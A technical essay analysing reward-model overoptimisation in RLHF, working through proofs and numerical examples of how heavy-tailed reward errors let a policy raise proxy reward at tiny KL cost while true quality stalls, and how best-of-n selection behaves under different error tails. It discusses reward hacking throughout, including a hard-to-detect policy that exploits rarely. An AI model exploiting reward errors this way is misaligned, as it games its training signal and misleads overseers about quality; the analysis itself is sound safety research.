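The mismatch is clearest in the work of Kwa and colleagues, who found that open reward models looked light-tailed and proved that light-tailed, independent error does not lead to overoptimisation. Their preferred explanation is that the error depends on the quality of the answer, with the largest errors tending to occur on bad answers. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a more thorough search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

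## Why a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) prove that keeping the KL divergence small protects against light-tailed reward errors but not heavy-tailed ones. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies give answers that are on average only about as good as the base policy's, so the whole benefit of training is lost. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

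### Raising the mean at almost no cost

Theorem 1 is about distributions of a single number, such as a score. Let $Q$ be a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution $P$ with mean above $M$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) < \epsilon$.

The proof constructs $P$ by reweighting $Q$. For $P$ to achieve a chosen gain $c$, the construction uses a threshold $t$ much larger than $c$ and raises the probability of scores above $t$ from a tiny $\bar F(t)$ to $c/t$. It multiplies every probability above $t$ by one constant and shrinks every probability below $t$ by another so that the total is still 1.

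This moves probability $c/t - \bar F(t)$ from below the threshold to above it, so the mean changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \mathbb{E}_Q[U] = \left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right)\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[U \mid U > t] - \mathbb{E}_Q[U \mid U \le t]\Big)$$

If we measure scores relative to the mean of $Q$, the average above the threshold is more than $t$ and the average below it is less than zero. The last bracket therefore exceeds $t$, and the gain is at least $c - t\bar F(t)$. Because $Q$ has a finite mean, $t\bar F(t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the gain is at least $c$ in the limit.

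The ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, so the KL divergence has two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \left(1 - \frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1 - c/t}{1 - \bar F(t)} + \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

The first term vanishes as $t$ grows, because $1 - c/t$ and $1 - \bar F(t)$ both approach 1. The second term is at most $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. For every $a > 0$, a heavy tail lies above $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough, so $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is less than $at$ and the second term is less than $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero.

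Kwa and colleagues define heavy tails with an ordinary limit. The more general definition uses a limit superior, which guarantees that the tail lies above $e^{-at}$ at arbitrarily large thresholds $t$, but not at every large $t$. The proof still works because we can choose $t$ from those thresholds.

As the threshold rises, the policy needs less probability above it to gain $c$ points, but each unit of that probability adds more KL divergence. The tail determines which effect is larger. The table gives the KL divergence for $c = 1$, where the construction raises the mean reward by about 1 point in the light-tailed rows and by 1 to 1.5 points in the heavy-tailed ones.

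| Tail of the reward | Cost in nats, threshold 100 | Cost in nats, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Exponential, $e^{-x}$ | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Weibull, $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 0.044 | 0.0090 |
| Power law, $x^{-3}$ | 0.082 | 0.0017 |

Moving probability further into the tail of a Gaussian requires much more KL divergence for the same increase in the mean. For an exponential, the KL divergence required stays almost the same, and for the two heavy-tailed distributions it keeps falling.

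Moving slightly more probability to scores above $t$ makes the mean score grow without limit as $t$ increases, while the KL divergence still goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, giving scores above $t$ a probability of $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $1/t$.

Zhang and colleagues give a related example with no threshold. They draw $n$ independent scores with tail $e^{-x^\theta}$, where $\theta$ is below 1. They pick the highest score with probability proportional to $1/\log n$, and otherwise pick one at random. As $n$ grows, the mutual information between the pick and the scores, which is itself a KL divergence, stays bounded, but the average score picked increases without limit.

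The same recipe gives a practical policy that uses best-of-$n$ a fraction $f$ of the time and the base policy otherwise. Its KL divergence is at most $f$ times that of best-of-$n$. With $f = 1/\log n$, the divergence stays below 1 nat however large $n$ is. If the scores have tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, this policy raises the mean score by 8 points at $n = 1{,}000$ and by 15 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the scores are exponential with mean 1, the gain never reaches 1 point.

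### A worked example

Suppose the proxy reward $U$ follows a power law under the base policy, with $\Pr(U > u) = u^{-3}$ for $u$ above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so it looks harmless on ordinary answers. Only one answer in $10^{12}$ scores above 10,000, and such answers average 15,000.

Now raise the probability of scores above 10,000 from $10^{-12}$ to 0.001, which is the construction with $c = 10$. The mean reward rises by

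$$0.001 \times (15{,}000 - 1.5) \approx 15$$

and the KL divergence is

$$0.001 \log 10^9 + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 = 0.0197 \text{ nats}$$

For a Gaussian reward with the same variance, the square-root bound in Mroueh limits the gain at this KL divergence to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.0197}$, or about 0.17. Under the power law, the gain can be nearly ninety times as large. The same change has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so penalties based on chi-squared divergence behave very differently from KL penalties.

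A larger penalty weight doesn't solve the problem. This particular change stops being worthwhile when $\beta$ exceeds about 760. But raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 also increases the mean score by 15 points, adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence, and remains worthwhile until $\beta$ exceeds 50,000. For any $\beta$, there is a score threshold high enough that a similar change is worthwhile.

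The resulting policy would be hard to recognise from its output. It gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, in the same proportions as the base policy, so someone who read 100 answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### From scores to tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time rather than producing scores directly, and the KL penalty applies to each token choice. Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting using three features of RLHF. First, each token is appended to the text so far, so the current text and the next token fully determine the next state. Second, every answer ends, either with an end-of-text token or at a maximum length. Third, the reward depends only on the finished text.

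The first step is to reweight whole answers, multiplying the probability of every answer that scores above $t$ by one constant and that of every other answer by another, as in Theorem 1. Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions over answers equals the divergence between the resulting distributions over scores. In general, the divergence over answers is at least as large as the divergence over scores, because different answers can share a score.

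The second step is to construct a token-by-token policy that produces answers with their reweighted probabilities. Given the text so far, the policy picks each next token with its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along an answer gives the answer's reweighted probability.

The third step is to compare the penalties. The KL divergence between two distributions over answers equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences along the answer. Kwa and colleagues define the penalty as an average over tokens, which can't exceed the sum, so the penalty is also below $\epsilon$.

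In the worked example, next-token probabilities barely change for most partial texts, because the base policy would almost never continue them to an extreme score. But suppose the base policy would continue a particular partial text to a score above 10,000 one time in a million. The new policy multiplies the odds of those continuations by about a billion, so it reaches such a score 99.9% of the time.

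The proof allows any assignment of next-token probabilities to partial texts, so it leaves open whether a real network's parameters can represent the required one. It also considers only one starting text. A policy can't choose its prompts, so the relevant tail is that of the reward across answers to a given prompt. If scores look heavy-tailed only because a few prompts have much higher scores than the rest, the policy can't exploit that tail.

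### Why gold reward barely moves

In the worked example, let $A$ be the set of answers scoring above 10,000. The new policy differs from the base policy only in how often it answers from $A$, so the change in gold reward is almost exactly

$$0.001 \times \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V \mid A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]\big)$$

Suppose $V$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$. A policy that always answered from $A$ would have a KL divergence of $\log 10^{12} \approx 27.6$ nats from the base policy. The square-root bound limits the difference between the two policies' gold rewards to $\sqrt{2 \times 27.6} \approx 7.4$. The new policy answers from $A$ only one time in a thousand, so its gold reward changes by about a thousandth of that at most, which is less than 0.01 in either direction, while its proxy reward rises by 15.

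This calculation doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. The exploits can be as good or as bad as the tails of $V$ allow, and they are still too rare to change the average much.

Corollary 1 is the general result. If $V$ is light-tailed and reward errors make $U$ heavy-tailed, then as the KL divergence goes to zero, proxy reward can go to infinity while gold reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The upper bound on gold reward follows from applying Theorem 2, the guarantee for light-tailed quantities, to $V$.

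Gold reward is bounded only from above, because the definition of light-tailed covers only the upper tail. If the lower tail of $V$ (very bad answers) is heavy, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can still have a far lower gold reward. If both tails are light, gold reward has to approach the base policy's level.

When both tails of $V$ are light, a heavy-tailed error also guarantees a heavy-tailed proxy. Since $X = U - V$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

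$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sX}] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{2sU}]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{-2sV}]}$$

If $U$ were light-tailed too, the right-hand side would be finite for some $s > 0$, and $X$ would be light-tailed. A light-tailed proxy can therefore have heavy-tailed errors only if $V$ has a heavy lower tail that cancels them. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely in practice.

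If the gold reward also has a heavy upper tail, it can increase a lot even when the KL divergence is small, and the theorems don't determine how it changes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a related conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They study how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as the measure is optimised, and prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the two. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart with a light-tailed $V$ resembles the weak form.

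### The penalised objective has no upper limit

A second argument gives the same failure without constructing a distribution by hand. It uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) sets out for general probability measures. In the notation of RLHF,

$$\sup_\pi \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big\} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{U/\beta}\big]$$

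The right-hand side is $\beta \log Z$, which is infinite at every $\beta$ for a heavy-tailed $U$.

The formula as stated there assumes a finite expectation, so the infinite case needs one more step. If we cap every score at $m$, the reward is bounded, so the formula applies and the best achievable value is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\min(U,m)/\beta}]$. The policy that achieves this value does at least as well on the uncapped reward. The value grows without limit as $m$ rises, so the original objective has no upper limit.

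For the power law in the worked example with $\beta = 100$, the base policy's objective equals its average reward, 1.5. The highest achievable objective is about 7,240 if reward is capped at 10,000, and about 17,000 if it is capped at 20,000.

These policies are very different from the ones in Theorem 1. With the cap at 10,000, nearly every answer from the best policy scores at or near the cap, and the policy's KL divergence is 27.6 nats. The objective is unbounded in both cases, but here the reward and the KL grow together.

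### Whether training would reach such policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them, and the ordinary penalised objective doesn't favour the ones with low KL. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, answering from $A$ one time in a thousand improves the objective by about 15. Always answering from $A$ improves it by about 14,970, even after subtracting the penalty for 27.6 nats of KL. An optimiser that found these answers could therefore keep improving the objective by making them more common.

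Kwa and colleagues recognise this. They describe the low-KL policies as one family of high-performing policies and say the outcome depends on training dynamics. The KL divergence could go to zero, but they think it more likely that reward and KL would both go to infinity, "potentially allowing" gold reward to do the same. That possibility isn't very reassuring, because a large KL divergence removes the limit on gold reward but doesn't make it rise. Their results on selecting answers with high proxy scores include cases in which it doesn't.

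They identify two settings in which catastrophic Goodhart is more likely. In one, the objective saturates. Suppose training maximises

$$s\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $s$ is a function such as the sigmoid, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL term, but the argument needs a minus.) With a heavy-tailed reward, policies can bring this objective as close to 1 as one likes. Any policy within $\delta$ of 1 must have a KL divergence below $\delta/\beta$. Near-optimal policies are therefore very close to the base policy, and Theorem 2 keeps their gold reward from being much higher. This depends on applying $s$ to the average reward. Applying it to each answer's score would bound the reward and remove the heavy tail.

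In the other setting, developers cap the KL or adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL near a target. Gold reward is then bounded (Theorem 2), but proxy reward is not (Theorem 1). Kwa and colleagues think gold reward would probably end up near the base policy's level. They imagine a policy with three adjustable quantities: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. With a fixed KL budget, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or giving worse ordinary answers. Once proxy reward is large, giving worse ordinary answers lowers reward far less than exploiting less often does.

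Suppose quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and independent of the error. Raising average quality by $v$ then uses $v^2/2$ nats of KL divergence, so at that point further improvement adds about $1/v$ points of proxy reward per extra nat. In the worked example, exploits add more than 700 points per extra nat. Maximizing proxy reward within the KL budget therefore raises average quality by only about 0.0014 standard deviations. Without the exploits, a budget of half a nat would raise it by a full standard deviation.

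All of this depends on the optimiser finding the extreme answers. Reinforcement learning works from samples, and in the worked example, 76,800 samples from the base policy have about an 8 in 100 million chance of including a score above 10,000. The highest score would typically be around 50. The policy could still reach the extreme answers in stages, if learning from answers that score 50 makes answers that score 500 more likely. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, which the theorems don't cover. Developers might also notice the problem, since a single score of 10,000 would stand out in the training logs.

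Even without a KL penalty, a policy can leave a loophole unused if it rarely samples it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) trained policies for 300 steps with a language model as the judge and no KL penalty. In one control, the judge accepted every answer in an incorrect format. The policy began to exploit this from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy facing the same judge produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the loophole.

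However, *SimHack* (2026) reports that even a policy that rarely exploits its reward at first may find an exploit during training and quickly come to use it more often. The forecasts proposed in the paper therefore use the whole training recipe, including the order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples.

With ordinary rewards, training methods also achieve less than is theoretically possible. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. It compared this limit with the best runs of PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. All three were well below the limit at every KL divergence tested, while best-of-n came close to it.

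This makes it less plausible that training would produce a policy as finely tuned as the one in Theorem 1. But the comparison can't show whether training would find rare exploits. The researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 base-policy answers per prompt, so they would almost certainly have missed an answer with a probability of $10^{-12}$. Their proof that the estimate converges also requires $Z$ to be finite, but $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward.

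Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test by making a reward heavy-tailed on purpose. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for dialogue, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model, using a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. A stronger reward model supplied the gold score. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the scores, so the eighth power turns a 3 into 6,561.

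With the transformed rewards, proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while gold reward rose and then collapsed. KL-regularised training can therefore fail badly when the reward is heavy-tailed. But the policies moved further from the base policy as gold reward fell, so they don't match the vanishing-KL policies of Theorem 1 and look more like the case in which both terms grow. The transformation also magnifies high scores while $\beta$ stays at 1, so the penalty's weakness relative to the reward may explain part of the collapse.

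### Finite text and reward per nat

One objection to these infinities is that a language model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible outputs, so every reward has a maximum. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the KL-penalised problem has exactly one solution on a finite set, so Theorems 1 and 3, taken literally, never apply to a language model.

The objection is correct, but a maximum score helps only if it is low enough. Suppose no text in the worked example could score above 20,000. Moving the same amount of probability to scores above 10,000 would still produce a KL divergence of 0.0197 nats, and the mean score would rise by 13.7 points instead of 15.

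The finite version of the argument needs only three numbers. Let an exploit be worth $B$ points more than an ordinary answer, let $q$ be the probability that the base policy produces it, and let the new policy use it a fraction $f$ of the time. When $f$ is small but much larger than $q$,

$$\text{gain} \approx fB, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx f \log\frac{f}{q}$$

so the policy gains roughly $B / \log(f/q)$ points of reward per nat. The rarity of the exploit enters only through a logarithm. Making it a million times rarer adds just 13.8 to the denominator. A reward model is therefore dangerous in this respect if the size of its worst errors grows faster than the logarithm of their rarity, over the range of answers that the policy can actually reach.

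The same quantities determine what the penalised objective favours. If answers are either ordinary or exploits, tilting gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{B/\beta}$$

The exploit makes up half of all answers when $B$ is about $\beta \log(1/q)$, and its share rises abruptly around that point. For $q = 10^{-12}$, the share goes from 0.1% to 99.9% as $B/\beta$ rises from 20.7 to 34.5. Only a narrow range of penalty weights therefore produces a policy that exploits the reward model occasionally.

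This is why the height of the reward's maximum matters, and not only whether the reward is bounded. In the power-law example with $\beta = 100$, the base policy reaches a cap of 1,000 with probability $10^{-9}$, so an exploit would need a reward of about 2,070 to dominate the optimal policy. The cap rules this out, so the optimal policy stays almost the same as the base policy, and the objective rises only from 1.5 to 1.51. With the same $\beta$ and a cap of 10,000, an exploit needs a reward of about 2,760, which is far below the cap, so the optimal policy produces almost nothing but exploits.

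Kwa and colleagues provide a real example of a harmless case, in which a high-scoring output gains little reward for the KL divergence it adds. They used an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens to find sequences that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, only a few points above the average for ordinary text from Llama 2-chat, and its log-probability under Llama was about -1,340. They calculate that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026 points, or roughly 0.002 points per nat.

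The table shows how far this exploit is from being worthwhile. It assumes that the policy uses the exploit for 1% of its answers.

| Probability under the base policy | KL cost in nats | Advantage in score needed to gain 1 point per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.22 | 22 |
| 1 in $10^{582}$ (the Starling sequence) | 13.3 | 1,330 |

A search for individual strings tends to end up in the bottom row, because almost any string of more than a hundred tokens is extremely improbable. The relevant $q$ is the total probability of all answers that trigger the same flaw. Millions of different answers can trigger a flaw such as overrating a certain tone or format, and the base policy may already produce one of them once every few thousand attempts. Even if such a flaw adds only a few points of reward, exploiting it is a better use of KL than producing the strangest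 string a search can find.

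## What happens to true quality when the highest-scoring answers are selected

The theorems about the KL penalty leave open which policy training will find. Selection removes that uncertainty. Suppose the base policy writes many answers to one prompt and a developer keeps only those with a proxy reward of at least $t$. The survivors have an average gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V \mid U \ge t]$$

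and their average depends on $t$ and on the two distributions, with no training dynamics to worry about. Kwa and colleagues work out where it goes as $t$ rises, on the assumption that the error $X$ is independent of quality $V$. That assumption is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of the tails, so it applies to everything below except where the text drops it.

When the error is independent of true quality, selection can't push average quality below the base policy's level, whatever the tails look like. An answer of quality $v$ passes the threshold $t$ if its error is at least $t - v$, which happens with probability $\bar F_X(t - v)$. This probability never falls as $v$ rises, so a better answer is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

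### From thresholds to best-of-n

Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but it is closely related. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write its average gold reward as

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the expected gold reward of an answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the base policy's answers. As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards $u = 1$. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time.

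This weight is also a mixture of thresholds. For $n \ge 2$, best-of-n is equivalent to drawing a random fraction $F$ and then picking an answer at random from the top $F$ of scores. The fraction has density $n(n-1)(1-F)^{n-2}F$ and mean $2/(n+1)$, and averaging over $F$ recovers the weight $nu^{n-1}$. So if the average quality of the top-scoring fraction approaches a limit as the fraction shrinks, the average quality of best-of-n answers approaches the same limit as $n$ grows.

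### One huge error or two moderate values

Whether high quality, a large error or some of each best explains a very high proxy score depends on the shape of the tails.

When two independent quantities with the same distribution add up to a large total, the distribution's tails determine whether two moderate values or one huge value is the more likely explanation. If both are standard Gaussians and the total is 10, an even split has a density proportional to $e^{-25}$ and a split of 10 and 0 has $e^{-50}$, so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If both are exponential, every split is equally likely. With heavier tails, one huge value is more likely. For example, if the density falls like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ and the total is 100, an even split gives $e^{-14.1}$ and a split of 100 and 0 gives $e^{-10}$, so the uneven split is about 60 times as likely.

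The formal version of this property is subexponentiality. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)}{\Pr(X_1 > x)} = 2$$

The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high level is also about twice the chance for one draw, so the condition means that a large sum almost always includes one large draw. For exponential variables with mean 1, the ratio is $1 + x$, which grows without limit. Subexponentiality is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, but power laws, log-normal distributions and Weibull distributions with an exponent below 1 all satisfy it.

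### Heavy-tailed error: quality returns to the base average

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues assumes that $X$ and $V$ are independent, $V$ has a finite mean, $X$ is subexponential, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $X$, meaning that for some $p > 1$, the ratio of $\bar F_V(t)$ to $\bar F_X(t)$ shrinks to zero faster than $t^{-p}$. Under these conditions, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as $t$ grows, so keeping only the highest-scoring answers gives about the same average true quality as keeping them all.

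The proof compares the quality of the selected answers with the quality of all answers. Selection multiplies the density of $V$ at $v$ by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{\bar F_X(t - v)}{\bar F_X(t)}$$

so the aim is to show that this factor has almost no effect on the average. Kwa and colleagues choose a function $h(t)$ that goes to infinity very slowly and cut the range of $V$ into four regions.

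- For $V$ below $-h(t)$, the factor is at most 1, and a finite mean leaves very little of the average this far out.
- For $V$ between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$, where nearly all answers lie, the factor is close to 1. The tail of $X$ is so flat that clearing $t - v$ is hardly easier than clearing $t$.
- For $V$ between $h(t)$ and $t - h(t)$, quality and error both have to be fairly large. Subexponentiality makes this much rarer than a single huge error, rare enough to outweigh the fact that $V$ can be almost as large as $t$.
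- For $V$ above $t - h(t)$, quality accounts for nearly the whole score. The margin between the tails makes such answers too rare to matter.

Only the second region survives in the limit, and selection leaves the distribution of quality there unchanged.

In this calculated example, $V$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the error $X$ follows the power law $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, which has a variance of 0.75. The last column uses a Gaussian error with the same variance instead.

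| Share of answers kept | Average gold gain, power-law error | Average gold gain, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Top 10% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Top 1% | 0.77 | 1.99 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| Top one in a million | 0.03 | 3.74 |

The shares are rounded. Mild selection works about equally well with either error. For the top 30%, it works slightly better with the power-law error, because more of that error's variance comes from a few extreme values and its ordinary errors are smaller. Under stronger selection, the results diverge. For a score threshold $t$ far into the tail, the remaining gain with the power-law error is about $3/t$, so it keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it.

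Here gold reward rises and then falls even though error and quality are independent, which the light-tailed models could not produce. It is unknown whether heavy tails caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because nobody has shown that their proxies had heavy-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n on synthetic distributions with $n$ up to 65,536. They gave $V$ a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian errors, gold reward rose throughout. With log-normal errors or Student t errors (3 or 5 degrees of freedom), it rose at first, then began to fall at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. In the sixth, which combined Student t errors with 5 degrees of freedom and a heavy-tailed $V$, it peaked near the largest $n$. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that they have no finite mean, gold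 reward stayed near zero from the start.

The gold reward falls sooner when the error has a heavier tail. For a bounded gold reward and an error whose tail falls like $x^{-a}$, Gui and colleagues prove that the remaining gain eventually shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/a}$. Halving it takes about 8 times as many samples when $a$ is 3, and about a billion times as many when $a$ is 30. In their simulations, which stopped at 512 samples, Student t errors with up to 6 degrees of freedom produced a clear fall at every level of correlation they tried. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced none, although the gain still shrinks to zero in the limit. The theorem would therefore make no practical difference to a developer using best-of-16 with errors like these.

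A small heavy-tailed component can go unnoticed in an error that otherwise looks Gaussian. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most about $n\delta$ times the range of the gold reward. A defect in the top one in 100,000 scores therefore barely affects the result at $n = 100$ but can decide it at $n = 100{,}000$. If true reward is still rising at the largest $n$ tested, that doesn't show whether it will keep rising at larger $n$.

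### Very light error: quality grows without limit

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. Let $r(t)$ be the chance that an error above $t$ is also above $t + 1$. If $r(t)$ goes to zero as $t$ rises, and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit, then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t]$ goes to infinity. For a standard Gaussian error, $r(5)$ is about 0.3%, and $r(t)$ keeps falling toward zero as $t$ rises.

For any quality level $c$, the proof compares the selected answers worse than $c$ with those better than $c + 1$. The ratio of worse to better answers is at most $r(t - c - 1)$ times what it was before selection. That factor goes to zero as $t$ rises, so the share of selected answers worse than $c$ does too. Since this holds for every $c$, the average quality of the selected answers grows without bound. The proof requires $V$ to have no upper limit, but it works however heavy or light the tail of $V$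 is.

This theorem needs more than a light-tailed error. If the error is exponential with mean 1, an error above $t$ has a 37% chance of also being above $t + 1$, however large $t$ is, so $r(t)$ never falls. For Gaussian $V$ with standard deviation 1, average quality then levels off at 1, the same ceiling as for the KL-penalised policy with this error.

Gui and colleagues bring the three outcomes under one rule, for a gold reward with an upper limit. Let $\lambda$ be the rate, in nats per point, at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. Attributing one more point of an extreme score to quality saves one point of error, and so makes the explanation $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely. They prove that the quality of the top-scoring answers approaches

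$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda V}]}$$

which is the average under exponential tilting by $\lambda V$. For Gaussian errors $\lambda$ is infinite and quality approaches its maximum. For exponential tails $\lambda$ is a positive number and quality levels off in between. For heavy tails with a well-defined rate $\lambda$ is zero, a high score carries no information about quality, and the average returns to where it started.

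Answers that are either right or wrong illustrate the middle outcome. Suppose the base policy is right 30% of the time, a right answer is worth one point, and the error has exponential tails with $\lambda = 1$. Selection can multiply the odds of being right by at most $e$, however many answers the developer samples, so accuracy never exceeds 54%.

### What happens within the selected group

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mainly track the correlation between $U$ and $V$ among the selected answers, rather than the average quality of those answers. This correlation indicates whether the proxy still helps to choose between the answers that remain. They work through several pairs of distributions.

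If gold reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, proxy and gold reward have exactly zero correlation among the selected answers once the threshold passes 1. Raising the threshold further doesn't change average quality. With a mean error of 0.1, this plateau begins when the developer keeps the top 10% of answers, whose average quality is 0.90. With a mean error of 1, it begins at the top 63%, whose average quality is only 0.58.

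With Gaussian gold reward and Gaussian error, the correlation among the top fraction $f$ fades roughly like

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2 \log (1/f)}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the gold reward. This is very slow. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 over all answers, 0.53 among the top 1% and still 0.35 among the top one in a million. A fading correlation isn't a sign of falling quality. Over the same steps, average gold reward climbs from zero to 2.4 and then 4.4 standard deviations. The correlation fades mostly because the selected answers have nearly equal scores, which leaves the proxy little to go on.

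With a uniform gold reward and power-law error, average quality first rises and then falls back to the base average as the developer keeps a smaller fraction of answers. The correlation drops below zero and then climbs back towards zero. It can get as low as about $-0.5$ when the error is small and the fraction kept is comparable to $\varepsilon$.

A negative correlation is surprising, because nothing in the set-up penalises good answers. It comes from how far errors overshoot. If a power-law error with tail $x^{-a}$ is known to exceed $x$, it exceeds it by $x/(a-1)$ on average, so a larger minimum means a larger overshoot. An answer of quality $v$ needs an error of at least $t - v$ to be selected, and if it is selected its average score is

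$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \ge t,\; V = v] = t + \frac{t - v}{a - 1}$$

which goes down as $v$ goes up. With $a = 3$ and a threshold of 10, the worst selected answers ($v = 0$) average 15 points and the best ($v = 1$) average 14.5. The worst answers needed the biggest errors to get in, and the biggest errors overshoot the most. Exponential errors overshoot by the same amount whatever the minimum, hence the zero correlation, and Gaussian errors overshoot less as the minimum rises, hence the positive one.

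The negative case is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart, but the harm is relative to stopping at a lower threshold. In the example above, the selected answers have an average quality of 0.53, slightly better than the base policy's 0.5, and raising the threshold removes that gain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) labels the combination of light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed error "weak Goodhart", which describes the eventual result better than what happens as the threshold rises.

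El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no theorem for log-normal error and a uniform goal. In their numerical computations, quality appeared to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. The result of Gui and colleagues covers log-normal tails, so quality must eventually return to the base average even if it does rise a second time.

### When the gold reward has a heavy tail too

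If quality also has extreme values, a high score may reflect high quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model both tails as power laws, $v^{-b}$ for quality and $x^{-a}$ for the error. If quality has the thicker tail ($b < a$), nearly every extreme score comes from extreme quality, and the correlation between score and quality among the top answers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter.

If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation is negative only when $b$ exceeds $a$ by more than 1. They state without this condition that it is negative and fades to zero, but the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only in that case. For smaller differences, the correlation is positive, and average quality grows without limit even though almost every selected answer was selected because of error in its score.

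Suppose $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 3.5, with both distributions starting at 1. Above a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of the selected answers scored that high because of their quality, but those answers have an average quality of 14,000. They raise the average quality of all selected answers to about 140, compared with a base average of 1.4. At a threshold of a million, their share falls to 0.1%, but the overall average rises to about 1,400. This is why Kwa and colleagues require $p > 1$ in Theorem 5. For power laws, their condition amounts to $b > a + 1$, which is exactly when the contribution of these high-quality answers to the average shrinks as the threshold rises. When $b$ is between $a$ and $a + 1$, as it is here, the typical selected answer scores high because of error, but average quality still grows with the threshold.

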